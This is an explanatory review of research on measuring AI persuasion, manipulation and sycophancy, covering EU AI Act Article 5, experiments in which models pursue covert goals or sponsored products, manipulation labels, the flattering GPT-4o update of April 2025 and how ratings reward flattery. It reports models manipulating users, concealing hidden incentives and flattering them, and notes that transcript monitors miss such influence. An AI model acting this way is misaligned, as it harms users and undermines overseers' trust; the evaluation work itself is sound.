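Article 5 of the EU AI Act, which has applied since 2 February 2025, restricts the marketing, deployment and use of AI systems that employ subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies if the techniques have the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour and cause significant harm, or are reasonably likely to. *Prohibited practices*, a summary by the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, stresses that these conditions must all be met. A second ban covers systems that exploit a person's age,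 disability or social or economic situation, with the same requirement of harm.

The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) exclude from the ban both lawful persuasion and manipulative or deceptive systems that are unlikely to cause significant harm. The false claim about the free backup tool is deceptive, but if it costs the administrator's employer $20 a month, it probably falls outside Article 5. Other laws may still forbid it. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

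*The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, a summary by the law firm Arthur Cox, reports that significant harm can be physical, psychological, financial or economic. Factors for judging whether harm is significant include its severity, duration, reversibility, scale and cumulative effects, and the vulnerability of the people affected. Small losses to millions of users might therefore count, though the guidelines set no numerical threshold. The summary's example of lawful persuasion is a personalised recommendation based on a transparent algorithm.

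According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, Article 5's ban on manipulation applies even if nobody intended to manipulate anyone. This matters for language models, which can learn during training to flatter or pressure people without anyone asking for it. However, no experiment can test all of Article 5, because researchers are not allowed to cause participants significant harm to measure it.

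### The DeepMind experiments

Akbulut and colleagues measured how often a system uses manipulative tactics (*propensity*) separately from how far the interaction changes people's beliefs or behaviour (*efficacy*). They tested Gemini 3 Pro in nine studies, one for each combination of three domains (public policy, finance and health) and three countries (the UK, the US and India). The 10,101 participants came from crowd-working platforms.

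Participants first gave their view on a scale from 0 to 100. About a third then read static cards, and the rest chatted with the model for at least five exchanges. In the *explicit steering* condition, the researchers gave the model a covert goal and told it to use specific manipulative tactics. In the *non-explicit* condition, it had the covert goal but no instruction to manipulate, and was told not to deceive anyone or invent misinformation. The cards were also one-sided. The investment cards, for example, gave three arguments for one fund and three against the other.

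Afterwards, participants gave their view again and decided whether to act on it:

- In the policy studies, they considered a proposal such as ending federal funding for US public broadcasters. They could then sign a petition and donate part of a bonus of $3 or its local equivalent.
- In the finance studies, they divided an imaginary $1,000 between a safe fund and a risky one. They could then ask to see a financial adviser and stake a further $1 of real bonus money on their chosen split.
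- In the health studies, they compared two supplements for sleep, digestion or inflammation. They could then ask to see a health adviser and give up some of their bonus for a trial pack.

The charities, funds and supplements were fictitious, but participants did not know that when they decided.

The researchers scored belief change in two ways. People who began neutral or on the model's side counted as *strengthened* if they moved at least half of the remaining distance to the model's end of the scale, for example from 60 to 80. People who began on the other side counted as *flipped* if they crossed the midpoint. A move from 49 to 51 therefore counts as a flip, while a move from 5 to 45 does not.

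The percentages below come from the study's counts, and † marks a significant difference from the cards. The last column compares explicit steering with the cards.

| Outcome | Cards | Non-explicit steering | Explicit steering | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: belief strengthened | 47% | 55%† | 56%† | 1.46 |
| Policy: belief flipped | 31% | 46%† | 49%† | 2.10 |
| Policy: signed the petition | 34% | 39%† | 40%† | 1.34 |
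| Policy: donated | 12% | 15% | 15% | 1.25 |
| Finance: belief strengthened | 17% | 42%† | 49%† | 4.76 |
| Finance: belief flipped | 35% | 62%† | 65%† | 3.44 |
| Finance: asked for an adviser | 17% | 19% | 20% | 1.20 |
| Finance: staked the bonus | 52% | 60%† | 62%† | 1.52 |
| Health: belief strengthened | 58% | 50%† | 59% | 1.04 |
| Health: belief flipped | 46% | 41% | 55%† | 1.42 |
| Health: asked for an adviser | 20% | 21% | 21% | 1.07 |
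| Health: paid for a trial | 10% | 10% | 11% | 1.16 |

An odds ratio divides the odds of an outcome in one group by the odds in another, and it can make a difference look larger than the percentages do. The share with strengthening rose from 17% to 49%, which is about 2.9 times as common, although the odds ratio was 4.76.

Akbulut and colleagues conclude that the model's influence was strongest in finance and weakest in health, but that ranking depends heavily on the cards. With explicit steering, fewer people strengthened their belief in finance (49%) than in policy (56%) or health (59%). Finance has the largest odds ratio for strengthening because so few people strengthened their belief after seeing the finance cards. Many did after seeing the health cards, which looked like reviews from a focus group. Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge that the cards may explain part of the difference.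 For flipped beliefs, finance ranks first by both percentage and odds ratio.

Participants' beliefs changed more than their behaviour. Only two of the six commitments, the petition and the staked bonus, differed significantly from the cards. The bonus is hard to interpret because participants staked it on whatever split they had chosen, so even someone who had rejected the model's advice could stake it. A long conversation may simply have made people more confident about investing.

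Participants in India also differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. In the policy and health studies, for example, they made commitments more often, even though fewer of them strengthened their beliefs. But these comparisons combine people who chatted with the model and people who read cards, and the tasks varied by country, so they don't show whether the model influenced people more in one country than another. Testing a system where people will use it is sensible, but this study supports that advice less strongly than the advice to test several domains.

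### More manipulation, same effect

To measure propensity, another AI model searched the policy conversations for eight tactics, including appeals to guilt, appeals to fear and false urgency. It found at least one tactic in 30.3% of replies with explicit steering and in 8.8% of replies with non-explicit steering. Even so, none of the four policy outcomes differed significantly between the two conditions.

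Individual tactics correlated with belief change in different directions. Participants were less likely to change their minds when the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to when it maligned a group or cast doubt on other sources of information. These correlations do not establish that appeals to fear backfire, because the model may have used these appeals when someone was already resisting. The correlations were also not corrected for the number of comparisons.

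Akbulut and colleagues say only that propensity does not *consistently* predict efficacy. Explicit steering, meaning instructions to manipulate, made no difference to efficacy in the one domain where they counted tactics and could compare the two measures. In the other two domains, it changed significantly more beliefs than non-explicit steering on three of the four belief measures.

The count is uncertain. The AI judge was right on 95% of clear examples that experts had labelled, but on harder cases it agreed with lay raters only 57% of the time. Experts agreed little with either the judge or the lay raters, though slightly more with the judge. The gap between 30.3% and 8.8% is probably real despite such errors, since the same judge scored both conditions, but the figures for single tactics are less reliable.

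Shen and colleagues found a similar gap between persuasive tactics and their effect. They applied existing methods for detecting manipulation and unethical persuasion to 1,035 conversations and compared the results with how far people's beliefs had moved. Only one of nine scores, a general rating of persuasiveness, correlated significantly with the size of the change, at just 0.14. Evaluators who audit only transcripts would therefore miss gentle conversations that change beliefs a lot, and could flag pressure that has no effect.

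Participants in the policy studies rated the model's helpfulness at 4.25 out of 5 with non-explicit steering and 4.24 with explicit steering, so an ordinary satisfaction question would not have distinguished the two.

### What the design cannot separate

Both versions of the model had a covert goal, so the experiments show what Gemini 3 Pro can do for someone who wants to steer people. They do not show how often it steers people who ask an ordinary question, because no participant talked to a model that was simply trying to help. For the same reason, the 8.8% is not an estimate of how often such a model would use manipulative tactics.

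The efficacy measure also counts every change of mind in the intended direction, including those caused by good arguments, which is why Akbulut and colleagues call it *persuasive* efficacy. In the finance studies, people could ask the model what a fund's risks meant, which they could not do with a card, and they may have changed their allocation because they understood the fund better. The one-sided cards reduce this problem because both groups saw one-sided arguments, but a conversation can contain many more arguments than six cards.

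Finally, each participant took part in one session and gave a final view straight after it, so the study cannot show whether a change in view lasted or faded within hours.

### Hidden incentives

One way to separate influence from good advice is to choose at random what the system promotes. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, did this with 2,012 regular e-book readers, who each chose a book to receive from a catalogue of 5,495. The researchers secretly made a random fifth of the books "sponsored". If the advice depended only on readers' tastes, people would choose sponsored books about 20% of the time, so anything well above that comes from the promotion.

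Participants used either a search engine or a chatbot running on one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Those who suspected a bias then named the books they thought the system had favoured. Detection accuracy is the share of those books that were sponsored, and participants who suspected no bias scored zero.

| How the shop promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection accuracy |
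|---|---|---|
| Search engine ranked them higher | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot listed them first, in neutral terms | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Moving from a search engine to a chatbot made little difference, but telling the chatbot to sell had a large effect, with no significant differences between the five models. The warning and labels lowered the share by 5.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Concealment reduced the chatbot's influence, but the chatbot still had much more influence than either version that only changed the order of the books.

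The chatbots rarely relied on fabrication, which was only 3 percentage points more common in descriptions of sponsored books than in those of other books. The tactics most closely linked to a sale were adding caveats to the other books and describing them without enthusiasm. A fact-checker could find no errors in such a conversation, so an evaluator is more likely to catch the bias by comparing how the system describes similar options, for instance by measuring the length of each description. When the chatbot was openly persuasive, its descriptions of sponsored books were 67 words longer on average.

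In the study by Shen and colleagues, participants talked with GPT-4o for five to ten turns about everyday questions on topics such as loneliness, investing and privacy. In most conditions, the model had a hidden incentive that was either harmful or *prosocial* (meant to serve the person's wellbeing). One harmful incentive was to make high-risk investments seem beneficial to people who asked about investing. Participants who talked to a model with a harmful incentive had about twice the odds of moving towards the harmful belief (odds ratio 2.01).

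Beliefs moved by almost 16 points out of 100 on average, but that figure doesn't account for direction. The median change was close to zero, and some of the movement may come from people placing the slider slightly differently the second time. The odds ratio is better evidence of steering because it depends on which way people moved.

### Can labels protect people?

*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) tested an interface that labels manipulation during the conversation. The 488 participants asked for advice from a version of Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite with a harmful hidden goal. For about half of them, a notice after the third reply warned that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, a tag under each manipulative reply identified the pressure as emotional, cognitive or social. Clicking the tag highlighted the phrase, explained the tactic and named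 the incentive it might serve.

People moved 15.30 points towards the chatbot's goal on a scale of 0 to 100 without labels, and 3.30 points with them, a reduction of 78%. The group with labels also rated the advice as more biased (5.55 out of 7, against 4.30) and was less willing to act on it (3.23, against 4.24). Confidence in their beliefs rose by about 11 points in both groups.

These labels seem to have worked much better than the "Sponsored" labels in the bookshop, likely in part because the DISARM interface identified the sentence meant to sway the user and gave a motive for it. A "Sponsored" label describes the book, so the chatbot's arguments still look like honest advice. But the two studies measured different things. Choosing a sponsored novel does a reader little harm, so some people may have seen the label and reasonably not cared.

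Manipulation labels will probably be less useful in practice. Smith and colleagues took the labels from the chatbot's own plan, in which it named its tactic before writing each reply. A company that wanted to manipulate its users would not publish that plan. When the researchers labelled replies from the text alone, two of them agreed only moderately (a Cohen's kappa of 0.35 to 0.49), and an AI classifier barely agreed with them (0.01 to 0.11).

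The other reason is that every participant talked to a manipulative chatbot. Telling people that a chatbot may be manipulative could make them reject whatever it recommends, or report less change because they don't want to look gullible. The experiment cannot rule out either. A follow-up could put the same notice and some false tags on honest advice. If people moved away from good advice just as much, the labels would have made them suspicious more than they helped them tell good advice from bad.

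Even with the labels on screen, people did not resist in 40.5% of their messages. They challenged the chatbot's motives in only 4.6%, and disputed the content of its advice about six times as often.

### What an ordinary usability test could add

An evaluator testing a finished product needs to find out whether the product as sold influences people, in which direction, and whether they mind. This does not require giving the product a secret goal. In the study by Shome and colleagues, people used an agent to plan how to spend $2,000 on their own development. A similar test with four additions could show whether the agent was selling its users something.

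Evaluators can measure changes in belief by asking participants to rate a few statements from 0 to 100 before and after they see the agent, such as "A paid course is a better use of this money than books and practice." Mixing these with unrelated statements makes the purpose less obvious. The evaluator should decide beforehand which direction would suit the provider and report movement in that direction, because averaging the size of changes regardless of direction counts random changes as influence. The first rating may make people stick to their answers to seem consistent. If the evaluator assigns people to groups at random, half of each group can skip the first rating to show whether it had an effect.

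Evaluators can measure an agent's influence by comparing its users' choices with those of a control group. A random half of the participants plan with a search engine or a printed list of options instead of the agent. The meaning of the result depends on the control, as the DeepMind cards show. Comparison with a neutral list measures the agent's total influence, including the effect of its good arguments. Comparison with a second chatbot that has no commercial interest would come closer to isolating the effect of commercial pressure. If evaluators can configure the product, it is better still to have the agent promote options at random, as in the bookshop experiment.

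This addition requires more people than a usability test usually has. If 20% of the control group and 30% of the agent's users choose a course that pays the provider a commission, an evaluator needs about 290 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Detecting an effect as large as the one in the bookshop, 61.2% against 22.4%, would take about 22 people in each group.

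In a **delayed follow-up**, the evaluator repeats the ratings a week or more later and asks people what they bought. All four studies stopped at the end of the session, and Shen and colleagues name this as a gap in their own. They cite a 2024 study by Costello and colleagues in which beliefs changed by a conversation with an AI stayed changed afterwards. Waiting is easier to justify with an ordinary product than in an experiment that deliberately misleads people, because those participants would keep the false belief until someone corrected it. Tracking influence over weeks of use needs a longer study, since both the user and the system can change in that time.

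To test for endorsement after disclosure, the evaluator explains how the system influenced people, for instance that it described the sponsored courses at twice the length of the others, and then offers the choice again. Salvi and colleagues asked participants to choose between keeping their book and taking $1, once before learning about the sponsorship and once after. Before the disclosure, 30% to 39% kept the book, with no significant difference between the conditions. Afterwards, the share fell by about 5 percentage points in the conditions where the chatbot had tried to persuade, by 3.2 points where it had only listed sponsored books first and by 1.2 points with the search engine.

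Salvi and colleagues see this as a sign that the persuasion produced real conviction, because most people who had kept their book still kept it, but that reading is a little generous. If about 35% kept the book at first, a fall of 5 percentage points means roughly one in seven of them changed their minds. And most participants preferred $1 to a book worth about $7 on average, so the choice is a poor measure of how much they valued what the chatbot had sold them.

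A person may also still endorse a choice because the influence worked. In the study by Smith and colleagues, telling everyone afterwards what the chatbot had been trying to do did not fully undo its effect. Among people who had seen no labels, willingness to act on the chatbot's advice fell from 4.24 to 3.63 out of 7. They were still more willing than people who had seen the labels during the conversation, whose willingness fell from 3.23 to 2.81.

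Endorsement is therefore better for detecting undue influence than for ruling it out. If many users reverse their choice once they know how the system influenced them, that is strong evidence that it bypassed their reasoning. If they don't, the evaluator still has to examine the method. The wording of the disclosure also matters, since a warning about manipulation would put some people off any product. The comparison is fairer if the disclosure describes plainly what the system did and the control group gets an equally detailed account of how its list was put together.

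## Why can satisfaction rise while users are worse off?

Users rate their satisfaction, one of the three parts of usability, using their own judgement, so a system that changes that judgement also changes the rating. A user's endorsement of a choice can be doubted for the same reason.

Suppose a database administrator deletes an old table without asking, and a colleague loses a day's work. She asks two AI assistants whether she was wrong. One says her decision was reasonable because nobody had labelled the table. The other says her colleague has good reason to be angry and suggests an apology. She might rate the first answer higher because it is better advice or because agreement is pleasant. The answer may also have convinced her that she was right, which would make it seem accurate to her. Her rating would then be biased by the answer she is rating. Testing more people does not remove this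 bias, because it tends to raise everyone's rating.

### Experiments with agreeable advice

In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) began by measuring how often AI models side with people who ask for advice. They used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Other users had decided that the poster was in the wrong in every case. Eleven models, all since superseded, sided with the poster 51% of the time on average.

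The preprint also reported two experiments with 1,604 people, and the version published in *Science* in 2026 added a third, bringing the total to 2,405. In two of the experiments, participants imagined being the poster in one of four such disputes and read a reply that either took their side or told them they were in the wrong. In the added experiment, the researchers told some participants that a person had written the reply. In the other experiment, which was live, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own in an eight-round chat with one of two versions of GPT-4o. The researchers had instructed one version to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as the opposite.

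The table shows the estimated effect of agreement, compared with disapproval, on seven-point ratings (0 to 7 for trust). All the effects are statistically significant.

| Rating | Imagined dispute | Imagined dispute, source varied | Live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I was in the right" | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the conflict | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the response | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
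| Trust in its competence | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in its integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Intention to return | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

In the live chat, agreement made people about 25% more convinced that they were right and 10% less willing to apologise or make amends, but they rated the advice 9% higher. When participants with imagined disputes wrote a message to the other person, half of those who had read an agreeing reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the others. Asking participants whether the advice was impartial would not have exposed the problem, because they described the agreeing AI as objective or fair about as often as the disapproving one.

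The main weakness of the experiments is that both versions took a side, so we cannot tell how much agreement raised people's conviction and how much disapproval lowered it. The ratings have the same problem, since few people enjoy a chatbot telling them their conduct is unacceptable. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral version and report that people often took neutral replies as approval.

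### Do later studies agree?

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) compared an agreeing AI with a neutral one. Its 1,364 participants had 12 conversations about personal matters over three weeks, except for a control group that had none. People who talked to the agreeing AI found the conversations more helpful and felt better afterwards than people who talked to the neutral one, but they were slightly less satisfied with their dealings with other people (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7). This is the most direct evidence that satisfaction with a product can rise while something its users value gets worse, although the difference is small and comes from an exploratory measure.

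However, in a separate experiment by the same team with 1,099 people, one conversation with an agreeing AI did not make participants blame the other person in a conflict more, or consider that person's perspective less, than a conversation with a neutral AI. Some of the effect in the earlier experiments may therefore have come from the disapproving chatbot, though the two teams measured different outcomes.

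Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, tested four versions of GPT-5.4-mini: one told to put accuracy first, one told to flatter mildly, one told to flatter strongly, and a default with no special instructions. When a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer, the accuracy-first version ended up right 81.9% of the time, the default 59.6% and the strongly flattering version 8.7%. Yet when 200 people each discussed policy questions with one of the four versions, the accuracy-first version received the lowest satisfaction ratings, averaging 3.76 out of 5 against 4.41 for the default.

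Participants changed their opinions about equally often with all four versions. Another 198 people used the same versions for feedback on emails, and the final emails did not differ detectably in quality. Satisfaction therefore varied without a detectable difference in outcomes, though groups of about 50 may have been too small to reveal one. The accuracy-first version may also have sounded colder, and Naveed and Fain could not separate the effect of its tone from that of its disagreement.

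More flattery does not always increase approval. Neither flattering version scored significantly higher than the default. In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026), Yu and Rau had about 1,000 people rate replies that ranged from critical to gushing. Trust and perceived competence were highest for neutral or mildly supportive replies and fell when the praise became strong. Their participants read a series of replies, which makes exaggerated praise easier to notice, whereas Cheng and colleagues showed each person only one kind. The two results are compatible if people dislike obvious flattery but not a calm, well-argued reply that takes their side.

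Ratings can also fall without any clear drop in influence. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people discuss a real conflict with a chatbot that agreed with them. Some saw a banner warning that it might agree with them "even when you are wrong". The warning slightly reduced their trust and their intention to return, but had no significant effect on their conviction or willingness to make amends. The paper's title slightly overstates this finding, because the data are compatible with a fall in conviction of about 0.2 standard deviations, which is more than the 0.15 the researchers had decided would matter.

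### How ratings shape the next version

A contaminated rating does more damage when a provider uses it to build or choose the next version. Suppose users are mistaken in 20% of their requests. They give a thumbs-up to 80% of answers when they are not mistaken. When they are mistaken, they give a thumbs-up to 80% of the answers that agree with them but only 50% of those that correct them.

| Version | Agrees with mistaken users | Thumbs-up, all answers | Answers that leave a mistake uncorrected |
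|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 77.0% | 10% |
| 2 | 70% | 78.2% | 14% |
| 3 | 90% | 79.4% | 18% |

The provider tries version 2 on a small group of users, sees more approval and releases it. If the provider also trains on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, answers like the approved ones become more likely, so the next candidate agrees with users even more often. This can happen without anyone wanting a flattering product, because users are honestly reporting what they liked and the provider is giving them more of it.

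Some evidence from a real product fits the first step. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used software to look for conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude that risked distorting users' beliefs, value judgements or actions. Among conversations users had rated, those with moderate or severe risk received a thumbs-up more often than average. The severe forms occurred in fewer than one in 1,000 of the study's 1.5 million ordinary conversations. People who press a feedback button may not be typical users, and the ratings do not show that the risky behaviour caused the approval.

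The loop may also have a limit, because if strong flattery earns no more approval than the default, more flattery will stop raising ratings at some point. But the default that Naveed and Fain tested already sided with the user on 72% to 80% of opinion questions, compared with about half for a neutral model.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Two OpenAI accounts, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* and the more detailed *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describe how user ratings contributed to a flattering update of GPT-4o. The company trains its models partly by rewarding answers that score well on several signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users like them. For this update, it added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that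 together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

OpenAI's offline evaluations, which test a model on prepared tasks, generally looked good. In an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small share of users and compares their responses with everyone else's, people seemed to like the update. Some of the company's expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and none explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems such as emotional reliance, but its release checks did not include a test for sycophancy. The company weighed the favourable results against the unease of a few experts and released the update because the users who had tried it liked it.

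The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that this behaviour was unacceptable, and that night it changed the system prompt to limit the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI then added sycophancy tests to its release process. It committed to blocking a release over behaviour problems, such as deception or personality issues, even if the evidence is qualitative and the A/B test looks good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing, improve its offline and A/B tests, try some models with volunteers first and announce even small updates.

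The accounts contain no figures, and OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment. OpenAI released several changes together, so it is impossible to tell from this case how much the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings contributed. But the case shows that a model can do well in a user trial and still be withdrawn by its maker within days.

Giving heavy weight to long-term satisfaction is a weaker remedy than the others proposed. OpenAI said it would do this because it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Measuring satisfaction later helps if users eventually discover that the advice was bad, but not if the system keeps influencing them in the meantime. In the three-week study, people felt increasingly understood by the agreeing AI.

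### When the user's preferences change

So far, the assistant has affected only the administrator's view of whether she got what she wanted. If it also changes what she wants, it is unclear which of her preferences an evaluator should use. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) compares several answers.

Suppose she can choose one of three assistants to review her database designs for three months. At first she wants blunt criticism so that she can improve. None of the assistants changes its behaviour during that time, but using any of them gradually changes what she wants from a review. Every month she rates the assistant she chose out of 10.

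| Assistant | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Total by earlier preferences | Total by preferences at the time | Total by later preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt | 8 | 4 | 3 | **24** | 15 | 9 |
| Gentle | 6 | 6 | 6 | 18 | **18** | 18 |
| Flattering | 2 | 5 | 9 | 6 | 16 | **27** |

We can judge the assistants by earlier preferences, applying the first month's rating to all three months, or by later preferences, applying the last month's. A different assistant scores higher under each method. A satisfaction questionnaire at the end of the third month would favour the flattering one.

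Carroll and colleagues find faults with judging a system by people's later preferences, their preferences at the time, or their earlier ones. Judging by later preferences gives a system the most freedom to influence people, because any change that ends in approval counts as a success. Judging by preferences at the time can also reward influence, if a short period of dislike leads to a long period of approval. In one of their examples, a system turns a man called Bob into a conspiracy theorist against his original wishes, because he will enjoy conspiracy content from then on. Judging by earlier preferences can also do harm, though it seems safer. A therapy chatbot that kept to them might go on encouraging unhealthy thoughts that its user would otherwise have come to question, and a system can even push someone into a life he once wanted but now hates.

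An evaluator cannot tell from the ratings alone whether the influence is undesirable. Ratings of 2, 5 and 9 could also come from someone who slowly learns to love a hard music course, and few people would object to that influence. Carroll and colleagues likewise note that the influence in their own examples can seem desirable if the story changes but the mathematics stays the same. The evaluator therefore also has to look at the method of influence, as in tests for manipulation.

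Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules, each of which can either reward undesirable influence or make a system too cautious to be very useful. One rule they propose accepts a system only if the person would rate it at least as highly as having no system, under every set of preferences they could come to hold. If working without an assistant were always worth 5 out of 10 to the administrator, this rule would exclude the blunt and flattering assistants, and only the gentle one could pass. In some of the paper's examples, however, only a system that does nothing passes.

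### What could replace an immediate rating?

One possible measure is later regret, which an evaluator can assess by asking people a month afterwards whether they would follow the advice again. Sharma and colleagues found users who had sent messages drafted by the AI and then regretted it, with comments such as "it wasn't me". These users had come back and told the chatbot, so nobody knows how common such regret is. A follow-up survey of all users would give a rate, and comparing randomly assigned groups would account for regret caused by bad luck. But people must notice that something went wrong before they can regret it. If the assistant has convinced the administrator that she owed her colleague nothing, she will not regret failing to apologise.

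The evaluator can instead ask people the system has not influenced. Her colleague could report whether they are working well together again, or outsiders could read her message without knowing which assistant she had used. Naveed and Fain had their emails judged blind in this way, but by another AI model. But outsiders are not neutral about everything. In their published reply to Meng's letter, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI* (2026), Cheng and colleagues agree that the right human comparison depends on whether people use the AI as an adviser, an editor or a neutral outsider. They had compared the models with strangers who had no stake in the dispute, and close friends might have judged differently. The other person in a quarrel also has interests of their own.

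A third method is to show the user an opposing answer and then ask for the rating again. The administrator would rate the reply that took her side, read the best case for her colleague, and then rate the first reply again. A large fall in her rating would suggest that her approval depended on hearing only one side. The rating could also fall because the opposing answer is more persuasive, so a second group should see the two answers in reverse order. In a related test, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues let 500 people try an agreeing, a neutral and a challenging AI on the same problem. After hearing all three, 54.6% most wanted to continue with the agreeing one. Seeing opposing answers may therefore inform people without changing what they prefer.

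For advice about people, judgements by outsiders protect best against contamination, because the system has not influenced them. Methods that use regret or opposing answers cost less and leave the decision to the user. When a question has a right answer, the evaluator can skip these methods and count how often the system corrects a user who is wrong.

### Is it paternalistic to overrule a satisfied user?

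An evaluator needs a good reason to call people worse off when they say they are happy with a system. Some users want comfort from a conversation and know they are getting it. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes users who defended ChatGPT's affirming style, including one who wrote as a mental health professional. People who chose the agreeing AI over the two others mostly said it understood them best or was easiest to talk to. They were no more likely than the rest to say it gave the most useful advice, so they do not seem to have mistaken comfort for expertise.

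The experiments also make a value judgement by treating willingness to apologise as good. In the live chats, nobody had established who was at fault. Someone who always takes the blame, or who has a cruel partner, might be better off feeling more sure they are right and apologising less. The average effect therefore doesn't show that any particular participant was worse off. Sharma and colleagues worry about harmful agreement, but they also warn that an AI can disempower users by replacing their values with its own, even with good intentions.

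This argument is strong against refusing people the kind of conversation they ask for, but much weaker as a defence of training on ratings. A person who presses thumbs-up approves of one answer and has not asked for a future model that disagrees less with everyone. People's wishes also conflict. Naveed and Fain cite an international survey in which people mentioned truthfulness more often than any other value they wanted from AI. A provider that puts ratings ahead of truthfulness is also deciding for its users which of their wishes counts.

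An evaluator can respect both wishes by asking people before the session whether they want support or an honest assessment, then checking whether they got it. This check doesn't cover effects on people who never used the system. If an assistant persuades the administrator not to apologise, some of the harm falls on her colleague, and her satisfaction doesn't show that he consented to it.

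## How can longer studies separate changes in users from changes in the system?

Regret and some other effects can take weeks or months to appear, so an evaluator has to go back to users later. By then the users have had practice and the provider may have changed the system, so a difference between the earlier and later scores may reflect both.

Suppose a company gives a database assistant to administrators who have never used it. In January they rate its usability at 70 out of 100 on average. The provider updates the assistant at the end of March, and in April the same people rate it at 66. The company concludes that the update made the assistant slightly worse.

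It could have learned more by letting a random half of the group keep the old version, and by testing newcomers on both versions in April:

| | Old version | New version | Effect of the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| New users | 70 | 64 | −6 |
| Experienced users | 78 | 66 | −12 |
| Effect of experience | +8 | +2 | |

Without the update, the January group would have reached 78, so the update lowered their score by 12 points. The 8 points they gained from practice hid most of that loss. Newcomers lost only 6 points. The 6-point difference is an *interaction* between practice and the update. Some of what experienced users had learned, such as how to phrase a request, probably stopped working on the new version.

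The visible change is therefore 8 − 6 − 6 = −4 points. A company that has only the scores of 70 and 66 cannot work out the three numbers behind this change, because a group that learned nothing and lost 4 points would produce the same scores.

### Collecting the missing scores

The company needs to keep a pinned copy of the old version to get the 78, because it can't collect that score once the old version is gone. For the top row, it needs new users at each wave of testing. Newcomers in April should rate the old version at about 70, as newcomers in January did. If they rate it at 75, something other than practice or the update has changed, such as what people expect of AI.

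An evaluator who cannot keep the old version running can instead have people start on randomly assigned dates. A change in the system affects everyone on the same calendar date, while practice affects each person after a similar number of sessions. To help tell which pattern fits, the evaluator can log the date and model version of each request and ask people to keep short diaries of what surprised them. Scheduled probes of the system can independently show when it was updated.

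Staggered updates show whether a loss lasts. Sadeghi, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Novelty and Primacy*, describe a "ladder" design in which groups switch to the new version one after another. On any given day, some people have used it for weeks and others have just met it. The design needs many users and a good deal of extra engineering, so the team, who work at Microsoft, propose a cheaper estimate from just two groups:

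User learning = (*T*ₜ − *T*₁) − (*C*ₜ − *C*₁)

*T* and *C* are the average scores of the updated group and the group on the old version, each measured in the first period and in a later period *t*. Suppose that by May the updated administrators' average rises from 66 to 74, and the average for those on the old version rises from 78 to 79. The estimate is 8 − 1 = 7, so 7 of the 12 lost points were a temporary effect of changing habits and the other 5 are still lost.

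In a simulation with 14 ladder groups, the method that needs fewer resources estimated the initial size of the effect with about half the standard error. But it counts anything that changes the gap between the groups over time as learning, including a seasonal effect that is stronger on one version.

A Microsoft test shows how the first days of a study can mislead. The company replaced the Outlook.com button on its news homepage with one that opened the Mail app, and clicks on the button rose by 28%. The difference then shrank rapidly from day to day. Sadeghi and colleagues think people kept clicking because they expected the old page, until they learned that the button had changed. A team that looked only at the first two days would have mistaken this confusion for success. Microsoft stopped the test early to avoid annoying users.

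### When ratings move and the system does not

Kuang, Soure and colleagues (2026), in *It Became My Buddy, But I'm Not Afraid to Disagree*, gave 12 usability evaluators two AI assistants that stayed the same throughout. Each evaluator had five sessions over three weeks and analysed three usability test recordings per session: one without help, one with an assistant prompted to act as a novice, and one with an "experienced" assistant. The experienced assistant found 76% of the known problems and the novice 54%. The researchers generated all the assistants' suggestions in advance and used a dated model version, gpt-4-0613, to answer questions live.

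Ratings of trust and efficiency were high in the first session, significantly lower in the second, and back up from the third onwards. One participant explained, "I got more critical once I noticed mistakes in session 2", and said that by the third session she knew what to expect. If a provider had released an update between the first two sessions, researchers running a before-and-after study would have blamed the update for the dip.

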